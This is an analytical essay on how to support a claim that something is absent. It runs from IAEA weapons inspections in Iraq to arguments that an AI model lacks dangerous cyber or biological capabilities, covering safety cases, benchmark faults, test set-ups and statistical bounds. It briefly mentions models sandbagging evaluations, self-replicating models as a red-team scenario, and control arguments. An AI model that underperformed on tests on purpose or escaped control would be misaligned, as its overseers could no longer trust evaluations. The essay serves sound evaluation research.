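Inspectors could instead state how probable it is that a programme exists. Intelligence analysts have long done this in words, and have had trouble making themselves understood. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for many years, describes an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he meant, and was startled when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

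Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75 per cent for "probable" and about 7 per cent for "almost certainly not". American intelligence adopted a similar scheme much later. Since 2015, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets its analytic standards, has defined "unlikely" as 20 to 45 per cent and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 per cent. ElBaradei did not use this scale, but it shows how differently readers could have interpreted his words. Someone who read his "not likely", about the aluminium tubes, as the directive's "unlikely" would have thought there was up to a 45 per cent chance that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges.

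Official definitions help only if readers see them. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), an online experiment in which 924 participants interpreted the directive's terms in short texts. Without a guide, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. A table behind a link or a pop-up note made no substantial difference. Putting the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", raised the figure to 66 per cent, but about a third of interpretations still did not match.

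Inspectors also write for governments that read their reports in translation. In the French text of the 1997 report, "policy judgement" became *jugement politique*, which can equally mean a political judgement. A French reader could take this as a hint that the decision would depend on politics.

### Confidence levels

American estimates also grade the analysts' confidence, which is different from probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that its chance of landing heads is about 50 per cent. Directive 203 therefore tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained that "high confidence" generally meant good information, or a question that allowed a solid judgement, and did not mean certainty.

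The distinction between probability and confidence is useful for claims of absence. Analysts who are shut out of a country may think a secret programme unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement. After a year of free access, they might give the same probability with high confidence, and a government would have much more reason to rely on their judgement.

In the 2007 estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, but with only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. The different ratings make sense because a halt can leave orders and messages for spies to find, while a programme that has not restarted leaves nothing. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding Iran's declared enrichment, but many people remembered only that Iran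 had halted its programme. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in February 2008 that in hindsight he would have changed the wording.

Confidence levels did not prevent mistakes in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq. The estimate listed with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. It also stated with high confidence that analysts were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs". Analysts can reasonably have high confidence that their sources are poor, but here they treated what they had not detected as something they knew Iraq was hiding.

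The Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) found that administration officials then dropped many of the remaining caveats from the assessments and used phrases such as "absolute certainty" and "leaves no doubt". Grading a claim protects readers who see the grade, but speakers can still leave the grade out.

### A number

A number such as "a 10 per cent chance" avoids the ambiguity of "unlikely", and a government can compare it directly with the level of risk it will accept. The extra precision can also carry information, although critics usually object that the number looks more precise than the evidence allows. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events to the ranges that common phrases stand for, including phrases recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts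 were consistently less accurate than the originals.

Inspectors can take only limited encouragement from the result. The forecasters answered questions whose answers later became known, so researchers could score them and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An inspectorate may wait years to learn whether it was right about one country, and it has few cases to learn from. It could give a probability range, such as 5 to 20 per cent, but would still have little evidence that its ranges were well calibrated.

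Readers given a single probability also cannot tell how much of it comes from the search. Suppose inspectors report a 5 per cent chance of a programme. They may have started at 50 per cent and found nothing in a search with a 95 per cent chance of detecting a programme if one existed, or started at 10 per cent and found nothing in a search with a 53 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, a government that was 90 per cent sure of a programme should fall to 31 per cent after the first search, but only to 81 per cent after the second.

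To make clear how confident they are that a state has no nuclear weapons programme, inspectors would have to publish how strongly they suspected it of having one before they looked. The state would surely object, and its allies on the IAEA's board would probably support it.

### What the search would have caught

Inspectors can avoid that problem by reporting how good the search was and leaving the starting estimate to each government. If they cannot quantify the detection probability, they can describe what they would probably have found and what they could have missed. This approach best fits the 1997 division of labour, because inspectors are experts on their own methods.

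In 1998 the agency listed much of what its inspections could have missed. The list included computer studies, purchases of bomb material, centrifuge components, copies of weapon documents and small-scale work on cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The agency named the first two again in March 2003. It was less specific about what it would have caught. It did not say how many centrifuges counted as "small-scale", or how large a plant would have to be before inspectors would probably notice it.

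Inspectors can support a claim of absence by testing their equipment. In May and June 1998 they flew radiation sensors over sites of Iraq's old programme, and made test flights to check how the sensors performed. For the first time, they could analyse the readings almost at once and send people to investigate anomalies on the ground.

Published limits also let outsiders work out what a search covered. Zak wrote that environmental sampling over wide areas could detect traces of small enrichment activities from at most about 30 kilometres away, depending on the weather. If that range applied to the agency's three air samplers in Iraq in early 2003, together they could have covered at most about 8,500 square kilometres at a time, or 2 per cent of the country. Two of them were moved around, so they covered more over several weeks, but the samplers would not have detected a workshop outside their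 range.

Inspectors have good reasons to hesitate before publishing all this. A state that wants to cheat can use the list to learn which work is safest to hide. Inspectors can reduce this danger by describing the size and type of programme they would catch, without revealing which sites they watch or when they will visit. They may also be mistaken about their methods, or fail to think of a way a state could evade them. A hostile government can quote only what they might have missed, and a friendly one can quote only "no evidence".

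Such a report would also make it clearer how to improve a search. Blix told the Council on 7 March that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. More inspectors would have helped little with buildings they had no reason to enter.

### An assurance that lapses

In 1997 the agency wrote that its investigation of Iraq's old programme had reached "a point of diminishing returns", although it was "not closing the books". By then it was putting most of its resources into ongoing monitoring and verification. In his article, ElBaradei described this as a way to obtain "continuing reaffirmation" that the programme was gone and that Iraq was not rebuilding it.

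Inspectors who can keep monitoring Iraq do not have to prove that it has no hidden remnant of any kind, even though doubt about the past remains. They need a good chance of detecting any attempt to turn a remnant into a weapon before it succeeds. Blix told the Council in 2003 that monitoring would continue after disarmament to "sound an alarm" at signs of a revival.

The chance that inspectors detect a revived weapons programme in time depends on how long the revival would take. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a secret programme each month, independent of the other months. If the state needs two years to make its bomb material, they have a 92 per cent chance of noticing in time. If it buys the material and needs only three months to finish a bomb, they have a 27 per cent chance. FAS warned in 1998 that in some scenarios Iraq might build a bomb before the monitors detected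 it, since all it lacked was the material.

The assurance also depends on continued access. Iraq began to restrict inspectors by nationality in late October 1997, and the agency suspended monitoring for about three weeks. When its staff returned, they carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days to restore what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what is where. They found that Iraq had declared every movement of equipment and put everything back. Inspectors could close such a short gap because they had a recent record to check against.

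Iraq restricted inspectors again in August 1998. It still admitted them to the sites it regularly declared, but not to other places with equipment that could serve a weapons programme. In September it refused them entry to a factory that they had inspected eight times before. The agency kept inspecting and found nothing prohibited. But Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 7 October 1998 from the Secretary-General*, passed on the agency's warning that the level of assurance was "significantly reduced". Further clean inspections were weaker evidence that Iraq had no programme, because Iraq now knew where inspectors could not go.

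When all access ended that December, the assurance began to weaken even though nobody had found anything new. Suppose an observer put the chance of a programme at 5 per cent on the day the inspectors left, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance each year that Iraq would start one. After four years without inspections, the estimate would be 38 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a finding from 1998 could not settle the question in 2002. Inspectors should therefore date their assurance from the last day on which they had access.

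When inspectors returned to Iraq, they accounted for all the critical machine tools they had inspected and tagged before leaving, according to the IAEA's April 2003 report. This restored part of the old record but did not cover equipment that Iraq might have bought since 1998.

### The March 2003 sentence, rewritten

Using what the agency had published by April, ElBaradei could have replaced his "no evidence or plausible indication" of 7 March with a description of the search:

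> Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, we carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations in Iraq and found no evidence that it had revived its nuclear weapons programme. We chose most of these locations because of the old programme, satellite images or information from governments. We found no discrepancy in the uranium under our seal and accounted for all the critical machine tools we had tagged. Our river survey was sensitive enough to detect medical isotopes. We could have missed weapon studies on a computer, laboratory work by a few scientists, a small group of centrifuges, or a purchase of weapon-usable material abroad. We had not finished reviewing Iraq's purchases or every possible route to a weapon. Our finding does not cover any date after 17 March.

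With this version, a government that doubted the finding could have said which gap worried it. If it feared a small group of centrifuges, the Council could have discussed how many Iraq would need, how long they would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and whether a few more months of inspections would reveal them. A government that feared a purchase abroad would have had reason to ask for better border controls and intelligence, since more factory visits would have helped little.

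The rewriting also shows a weakness in the published record. The list of what inspectors could have missed is fairly specific, but the list of what they would have caught mostly covers things they already knew about and were checking. The most useful addition would have been the size of the smallest enrichment plant they would probably have noticed.

The replacement has drawbacks, too. It is several times as long as ElBaradei's sentence, which has about two dozen words. It also omits his judgement that the governments' leads were not plausible, so he would have had to add something about the tubes, the magnets and the documents on Niger. American officials could have quoted the sentence that begins "We could have missed" and left out the rest. Iraq would have learned little new from the replacement, because the agency had been publishing similar lists since 1997.

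The longer version would probably not have changed minds in Washington, where officials were mainly asking whether Iraq was willing to disarm. For other readers, a shorter version might have kept more of its meaning when quoted: "By 17 March we had found no evidence of a revived programme at the 148 or so locations we inspected, but we could have missed small-scale work elsewhere or a purchase of bomb material." Someone could still leave out everything from "but" onward, though the date and the number of locations would remain.

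## What would show that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability?

When a company says that its new AI model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, it is claiming an absence, as the IAEA was in Iraq. Its staff have tested the model, and the model has failed the tests. How much these failures show depends again on how likely the tests were to reveal the capability if the model had it.

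An AI developer has one advantage over an arms inspector, because it owns the model and can test it as often as it likes. But it cannot let the model attack a real power station, and the same model may do badly in one test set-up and very well in another. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. The developer can also give such a model tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through a task by itself as an "agent".

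### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "inability argument" for the reasoning behind a claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability. This argument is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases.

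Clymer and colleagues use a robber and a diamond to explain the difference between inability and control arguments. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe even in an unlocked room. In a control argument, the robber is an adult in jail, and the diamond is safe only while the jail holds him. An inability argument therefore has to hold even if someone published the model and removed every restriction on its use.

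The argument starts with a red team, a group of testers who think like attackers and list ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. For each strategy, they devise a proxy task, a safer test that the model should be able to pass if it could carry out the strategy itself. For a terrorist who wants instructions for a biological weapon, an example of a proxy task is scoring above 50 per cent on questions about developing one. For a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet, an example is opening an account on a website for casual online work.

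If every model that could cause the harm could also do the proxy task, then a model that cannot do the proxy task cannot cause the harm. A model that passes may still be unable to cause the harm, since opening an account is much easier than surviving alone on the internet, but its developer can no longer use that test to argue that it is incapable.

Testers also have to make a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on examples of people doing the proxy task. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence that it lacks the capability than failing when asked only once. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a capability. The testers may have too few examples, the training may not work, or the model may be able to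 do the task in a way the examples do not show.

Two more claims have to hold. The model must remain incapable while people are using it, even if they train it further or give it better "scaffolding", software that helps it plan and use tools. The red team must also be roughly as inventive as real attackers. Both claims are hard to show, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety. They say developers should test easier versions of each task, because a model that fails even those is unlikely to become dangerous through a modest improvement. They rate the argument as potentially strong evidence, but think it extends poorly to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, so its developer could not honestly argue that it lacked them.

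*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build the margin into the safety case itself. In the paper's example, the safety case allows for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once improvements have used up this allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. The old one would lapse much as the IAEA's assurance about Iraq did when inspectors left, but the developer would have stated in advance when that would happen.

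### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument, applied to cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It is a template, so it contains no results for a real model.

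The template divides cyber risk into familiar and new kinds of attack, and divides the familiar kinds into risk models, each specifying an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the example it works through in full, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or does not.

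This table follows the example from the top claim down to the evidence. Most of the weak points come from what Goemans and colleagues call "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

| Step | What the developer claims | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | An attack of a new kind may do its harm before the developer notices, or the developer may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model |
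| Risk model | The model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | The list may leave out an easier route, partly because governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that could help with the attack would do well on the exercises | The exercises may differ too much from real attacks, or the developer may pick tasks that the model does badly |
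| Threshold | The pass mark matches what an apprentice can do | Volunteers in a study may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers |
| Evaluation setting | The tests cover the ways in which an attacker would use the model | An attacker may build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model |
| Result | The model scored below the pass mark | Testers may have made mistakes in running or marking the tests |
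| Elicitation | The score reflects the best the model can do | Attackers may have better training data or scaffolding and keep them secret |

Goemans and colleagues reduce the work by testing only the easiest risk models. They reason that a model that cannot help with the simplest harmful attack is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is reasonable if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI, but often they are not. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported that models could manage tasks 40 to 100 times longer in software and mathematics than in operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model might therefore fail at an attack that involves clicking through menus, even if a beginner would find it easy, but succeed at a harder one that consists entirely of code.

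The chain is also long, so small doubts about each claim can add up to considerable doubt about the conclusion. The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If a developer is 95 per cent sure of each of seven independent claims, the chance that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. The other 30 per cent is not the chance that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model can have a bad safety case.

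AISI accepts in its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold. The closer the scores are, the more likely it is that a small error in the test or the threshold would change the result. For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter.

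### Tests that fail correct answers

A model can fail a test because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 problems from real open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and the code that contains it, and must write a repair. Automatic checks that the model cannot see then determine whether the repair works. Programming is not dangerous in itself, but the Frontier Model Forum lists the test among the cyber benchmarks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have cited.

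OpenAI had selected the 500 problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers, who removed those with obvious faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a second audit, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these.

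The tests for 35.5 per cent of the audited problems were too narrow and demanded details that a correct repair did not need. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The tests for another 18.8 per cent were too wide. One problem described a single fault in mathematical software, but its tests also checked whether two other faults had been repaired.

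OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. But those are the problems that matter for an inability argument, which relies on failures. About 82 of the 138 audited problems were faulty, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent, so faulty tests could explain most of the best model's apparent failures.

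Models could sometimes exceed this ceiling because their training data included some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it had memorised the software's release notes. This contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while faulty tests make it look less capable, which is the more dangerous error when claiming that a model lacks a capability. A benchmark with both problems gives a score that could be wrong in either direction.

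OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public section also had serious faults.

One safeguard is to check that people can pass a test before concluding anything from a model's failure. This is expensive for a test with hundreds of problems, but without it a developer cannot tell whether the model failed because it lacks the capability or because the problems are impossible to solve.

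### One model, two test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 passes that check. It is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and people have solved all of them. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. The model needs a "harness", software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves.

In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

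These are the best results for each harness, and they come from different effort settings, which control how long the model reasons. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is wider at every level below the maximum. Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other at "high" effort, and 17.5 and 98.0 per cent at "low" effort. A tester who had used only the Standard harness at low effort would have seen a rather weak player, and could have repeated the test many times without discovering the mistake.

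OpenAI had explained in July how this could happen. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the games of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and short notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI corrected both problems, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large difference in its own tests of Astra.

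ARC Prize will continue to publish both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, so the comparison is fair. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. An argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs something closer to the second, since an attacker has no reason to restrict the model to minimal conditions.

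Even the higher score only shows what the model could do in that set-up. Completing a task proves that a model is capable of it, provided the model had not seen the answer, but a model that fails might succeed on another attempt or with different tools. Goemans and colleagues therefore want testers who are worried about sophisticated attackers to keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no known method is likely to produce a large gain. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

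### Nine people who finished

Some claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are about what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

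The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The AI group's completion rate was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial produced only nine successes, too few to estimate the effect of AI precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting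 a doubling of the odds of success.

A reader who thought there was an even chance that AI doubles the odds should lower that only to about 40 per cent, using the formula for non-significant results. The direction of the result justifies a somewhat lower figure, but not one low enough to dismiss the possibility. The trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect.

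After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end equals that of the main result, but this interval concerns a single task and depends on the model's assumptions. It is some evidence against a very large effect, but not good evidence that there is no effect. Participants with AI also got further on average. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI grew cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without it.

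The trial also had an elicitation problem. Participants received four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may well use AI this clumsily in real life, so the trial is informative about them, but someone with more practice might get more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is right for these participants, but nine successes are too few to support it as a general claim.

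### How far a result extends

A sound test can also run out of difficult tasks. METR measures a model by its "time horizon". It estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the curve crosses 50 per cent at four hours, the model has a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours, and METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert that long.

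By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The collection has too few long tasks. After an expansion that METR (2026) reported in January, 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more. A model that passes nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and there would be little data to distinguish the two. A developer could not use these tasks to show that such a model is incapable of a month's work.

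Even horizons below the ceiling are uncertain. METR's estimates of how long people take are rough, and in March METR (2026) judged that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a result can go out of date. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours. No model had finished it until spring 2026. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude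 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Ten attempts is a small sample. Two versions that each finish about half their attempts in the long run would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. In any case, the May results covered a different version of the model from the April results, though both had the same name. Epoch AI, a research institute, attributes part of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview to this, because some people were citing tests of the weaker version.

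Even if a model had failed all ten attempts, it might still have had the capability. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts in 35 per cent of such tests, and a real attacker can try again. The result also depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and according to The Decoder, performance was still improving at that limit.

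Counting completed steps gives more warning than counting completed attacks. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Someone who looked only at completed attacks would have called Opus 4.6 incapable, though it was getting halfway. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to measure this kind of margin.

The simulation can also overstate what a model could do in the real world. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such ranges may have no defenders, whereas a company under attack might notice the intruder and shut it out. Success on the range therefore does not prove that a model could take over a defended network, but the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of taking over an undefended one.

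### Upper bounds on what nobody has seen

Several 2026 papers try to replace "we found nothing" with a number. They mostly concern how often a model does something harmful, rather than whether it ever could. The two questions are related, because a model that succeeds at an attack once in ten thousand attempts has the capability to some degree.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) begins with a test in which a model gives no harmful answers at all. The paper compares two hypotheses: an elevated rate of harm, p₁, and an acceptable rate, p₀. If testers send n prompts and see no harm, the likelihood ratio is

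[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If the elevated rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the elevated rate by 0.77. An observer who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the elevated one a probability of 44 per cent. To multiply the odds by 0.05, testers would need about 6,000 clean prompts. If both rates were ten times lower, they would need 60,000, because a clean test of a given size is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer.

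A model's developer may not report how many trials it ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one published result from each of several developers, and points out that a rate of 0 per cent supports no conclusion about how rare the behaviour is unless the number of trials is given. Readers also need to know what the developer was counting. The OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. A hundred failed attempts at one task are strong evidence about that task but weak evidence about others, so nobody should treat them as a hundred independent trials. Because the paper selected only one result per developer, it cannot show how common such reporting is.

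Testers also rarely know all the ways a model can go wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the probability that the next use of a model will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound is "anytime-valid", meaning it holds throughout the testing. With an ordinary confidence interval, testers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they keep checking and stop when the result looks good, they will be wrong more often than the interval's stated error rate.

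The bound relies on an e-process, which works like a series of bets. Suppose a tester wants to reject the hypothesis that at least 1 per cent of sessions with a model contain a failure. She starts with £1 and bets all her money on each session being clean. A clean session multiplies her money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses it all. If the hypothesis is true, these bets are at best fair, so her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If she reaches £20, she can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95 per cent confidence. That takes 299 clean sessions in a row, which agrees with the rule of three, but she may look at the results after every session and stop whenever she likes. If she stakes only part of her money each time, one failure does not end the test.

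The probability of encountering an unseen kind of failure falls each time testers discover a new one, which is presumably why the paper combines many such bets and starts a new one at every step. It also counts the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. A high count suggests that more kinds remain undiscovered. According to a classic estimate by the statisticians Good and Turing, if 20 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 20 in 1,000.

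The paper checks the method on 4,961 programming sessions in which the number of failures of each kind is known. It draws 3,000 sessions at random, repeats this 1,000 times, and compares the bound with the true probability of an unseen failure. This is like flying radiation sensors over a known source before using them in a search. Testers of a new model cannot compare the bound with the true probability, because they do not know it.

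*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) deals with harms that take several steps, such as a long cyberattack. A complete success may be so rare that testers never see one. The paper therefore divides the attack into milestones and estimates the chance of reaching each from the one before. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of the whole attack.

Suppose an attack has four milestones, and the model gets from each to the next in 10 of 100 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate for the whole attack is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Ten successes in 100 would be very unlikely if the true rate were 20 per cent or more, so testers can use 20 per cent as an upper bound for each milestone. At that rate, the whole attack would succeed 0.2⁴ of the time, or once in 625 attempts. Testing the milestones separately takes 400 attempts in total. Running the complete attack 400 times without a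 success would lower the bound only to about one in 133, and reaching one in 625 would take nearly 1,900 attempts without a success.

The saving depends on the milestones. To test the third step, testers have to recreate the position the model would be in after the second, and their version may be harder than the one the model would have reached by itself. Like the red team in the inability argument, they may also miss a route that lets the model skip a milestone, in which case the product of the step probabilities no longer limits its chance of success.

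A random sample also has to resemble the use the developer is worried about. A bound from ordinary programming sessions may be valid for ordinary programmers, but an attacker chooses his requests and can keep changing them. If he finds one that works, he can use it every time, even if it would have turned up in fewer than one in a million ordinary sessions.

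## Who should bear the burden of proof for an AI system, and what should the claim say?

Tests often don't settle whether an AI model has a dangerous capability. Some developers have taken on the burden of proof in these cases. They apply extra safeguards to a model unless they can show that it falls well short of the capability.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took on the burden of proof in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set "capability thresholds" and linked them to sets of safeguards. Anthropic promised to test whether its models were far enough below the thresholds to keep their ordinary safeguards. If it was "unable to make the required showing", it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic also had to show that, barring surprising advances, the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with enhancements that became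 widely available after its training.

### From "could not rule out" to "meets"

Anthropic released its first model under the stricter safeguards, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. It cited the model's clear improvement over its predecessor on some proxy tasks. Some outside testers had also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

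None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic still added software that blocks certain biological information. It also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop outsiders from stealing the model. It said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the agent's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would take a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without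 comprehensive safeguards.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. SecureBio, an outside testing group, gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. But it still failed the hard virology questions that o3 had failed, and experts found that it made errors that could set back a fairly experienced attacker by months. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been very close to the High threshold, and that several gains that each looked minor could together push a model over it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of risk.

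In the same card, OpenAI reported that the agent was below High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3. No model could complete a simulated attack on a small online shop without being given part of the solution. OpenAI cautioned that its scores on hacking exercises were probably "lower bounds", because better elicitation could raise them. Lower bounds are an awkward basis for a negative finding, which needs an upper bound on what the model can do.

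OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains most clearly what "cannot rule out" means. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test and a pass mark for each skill, and treated passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. If a model failed any test, OpenAI could argue that it was unable to cause such harm. Passing all three ruled out that argument but did not prove that the model was dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three.

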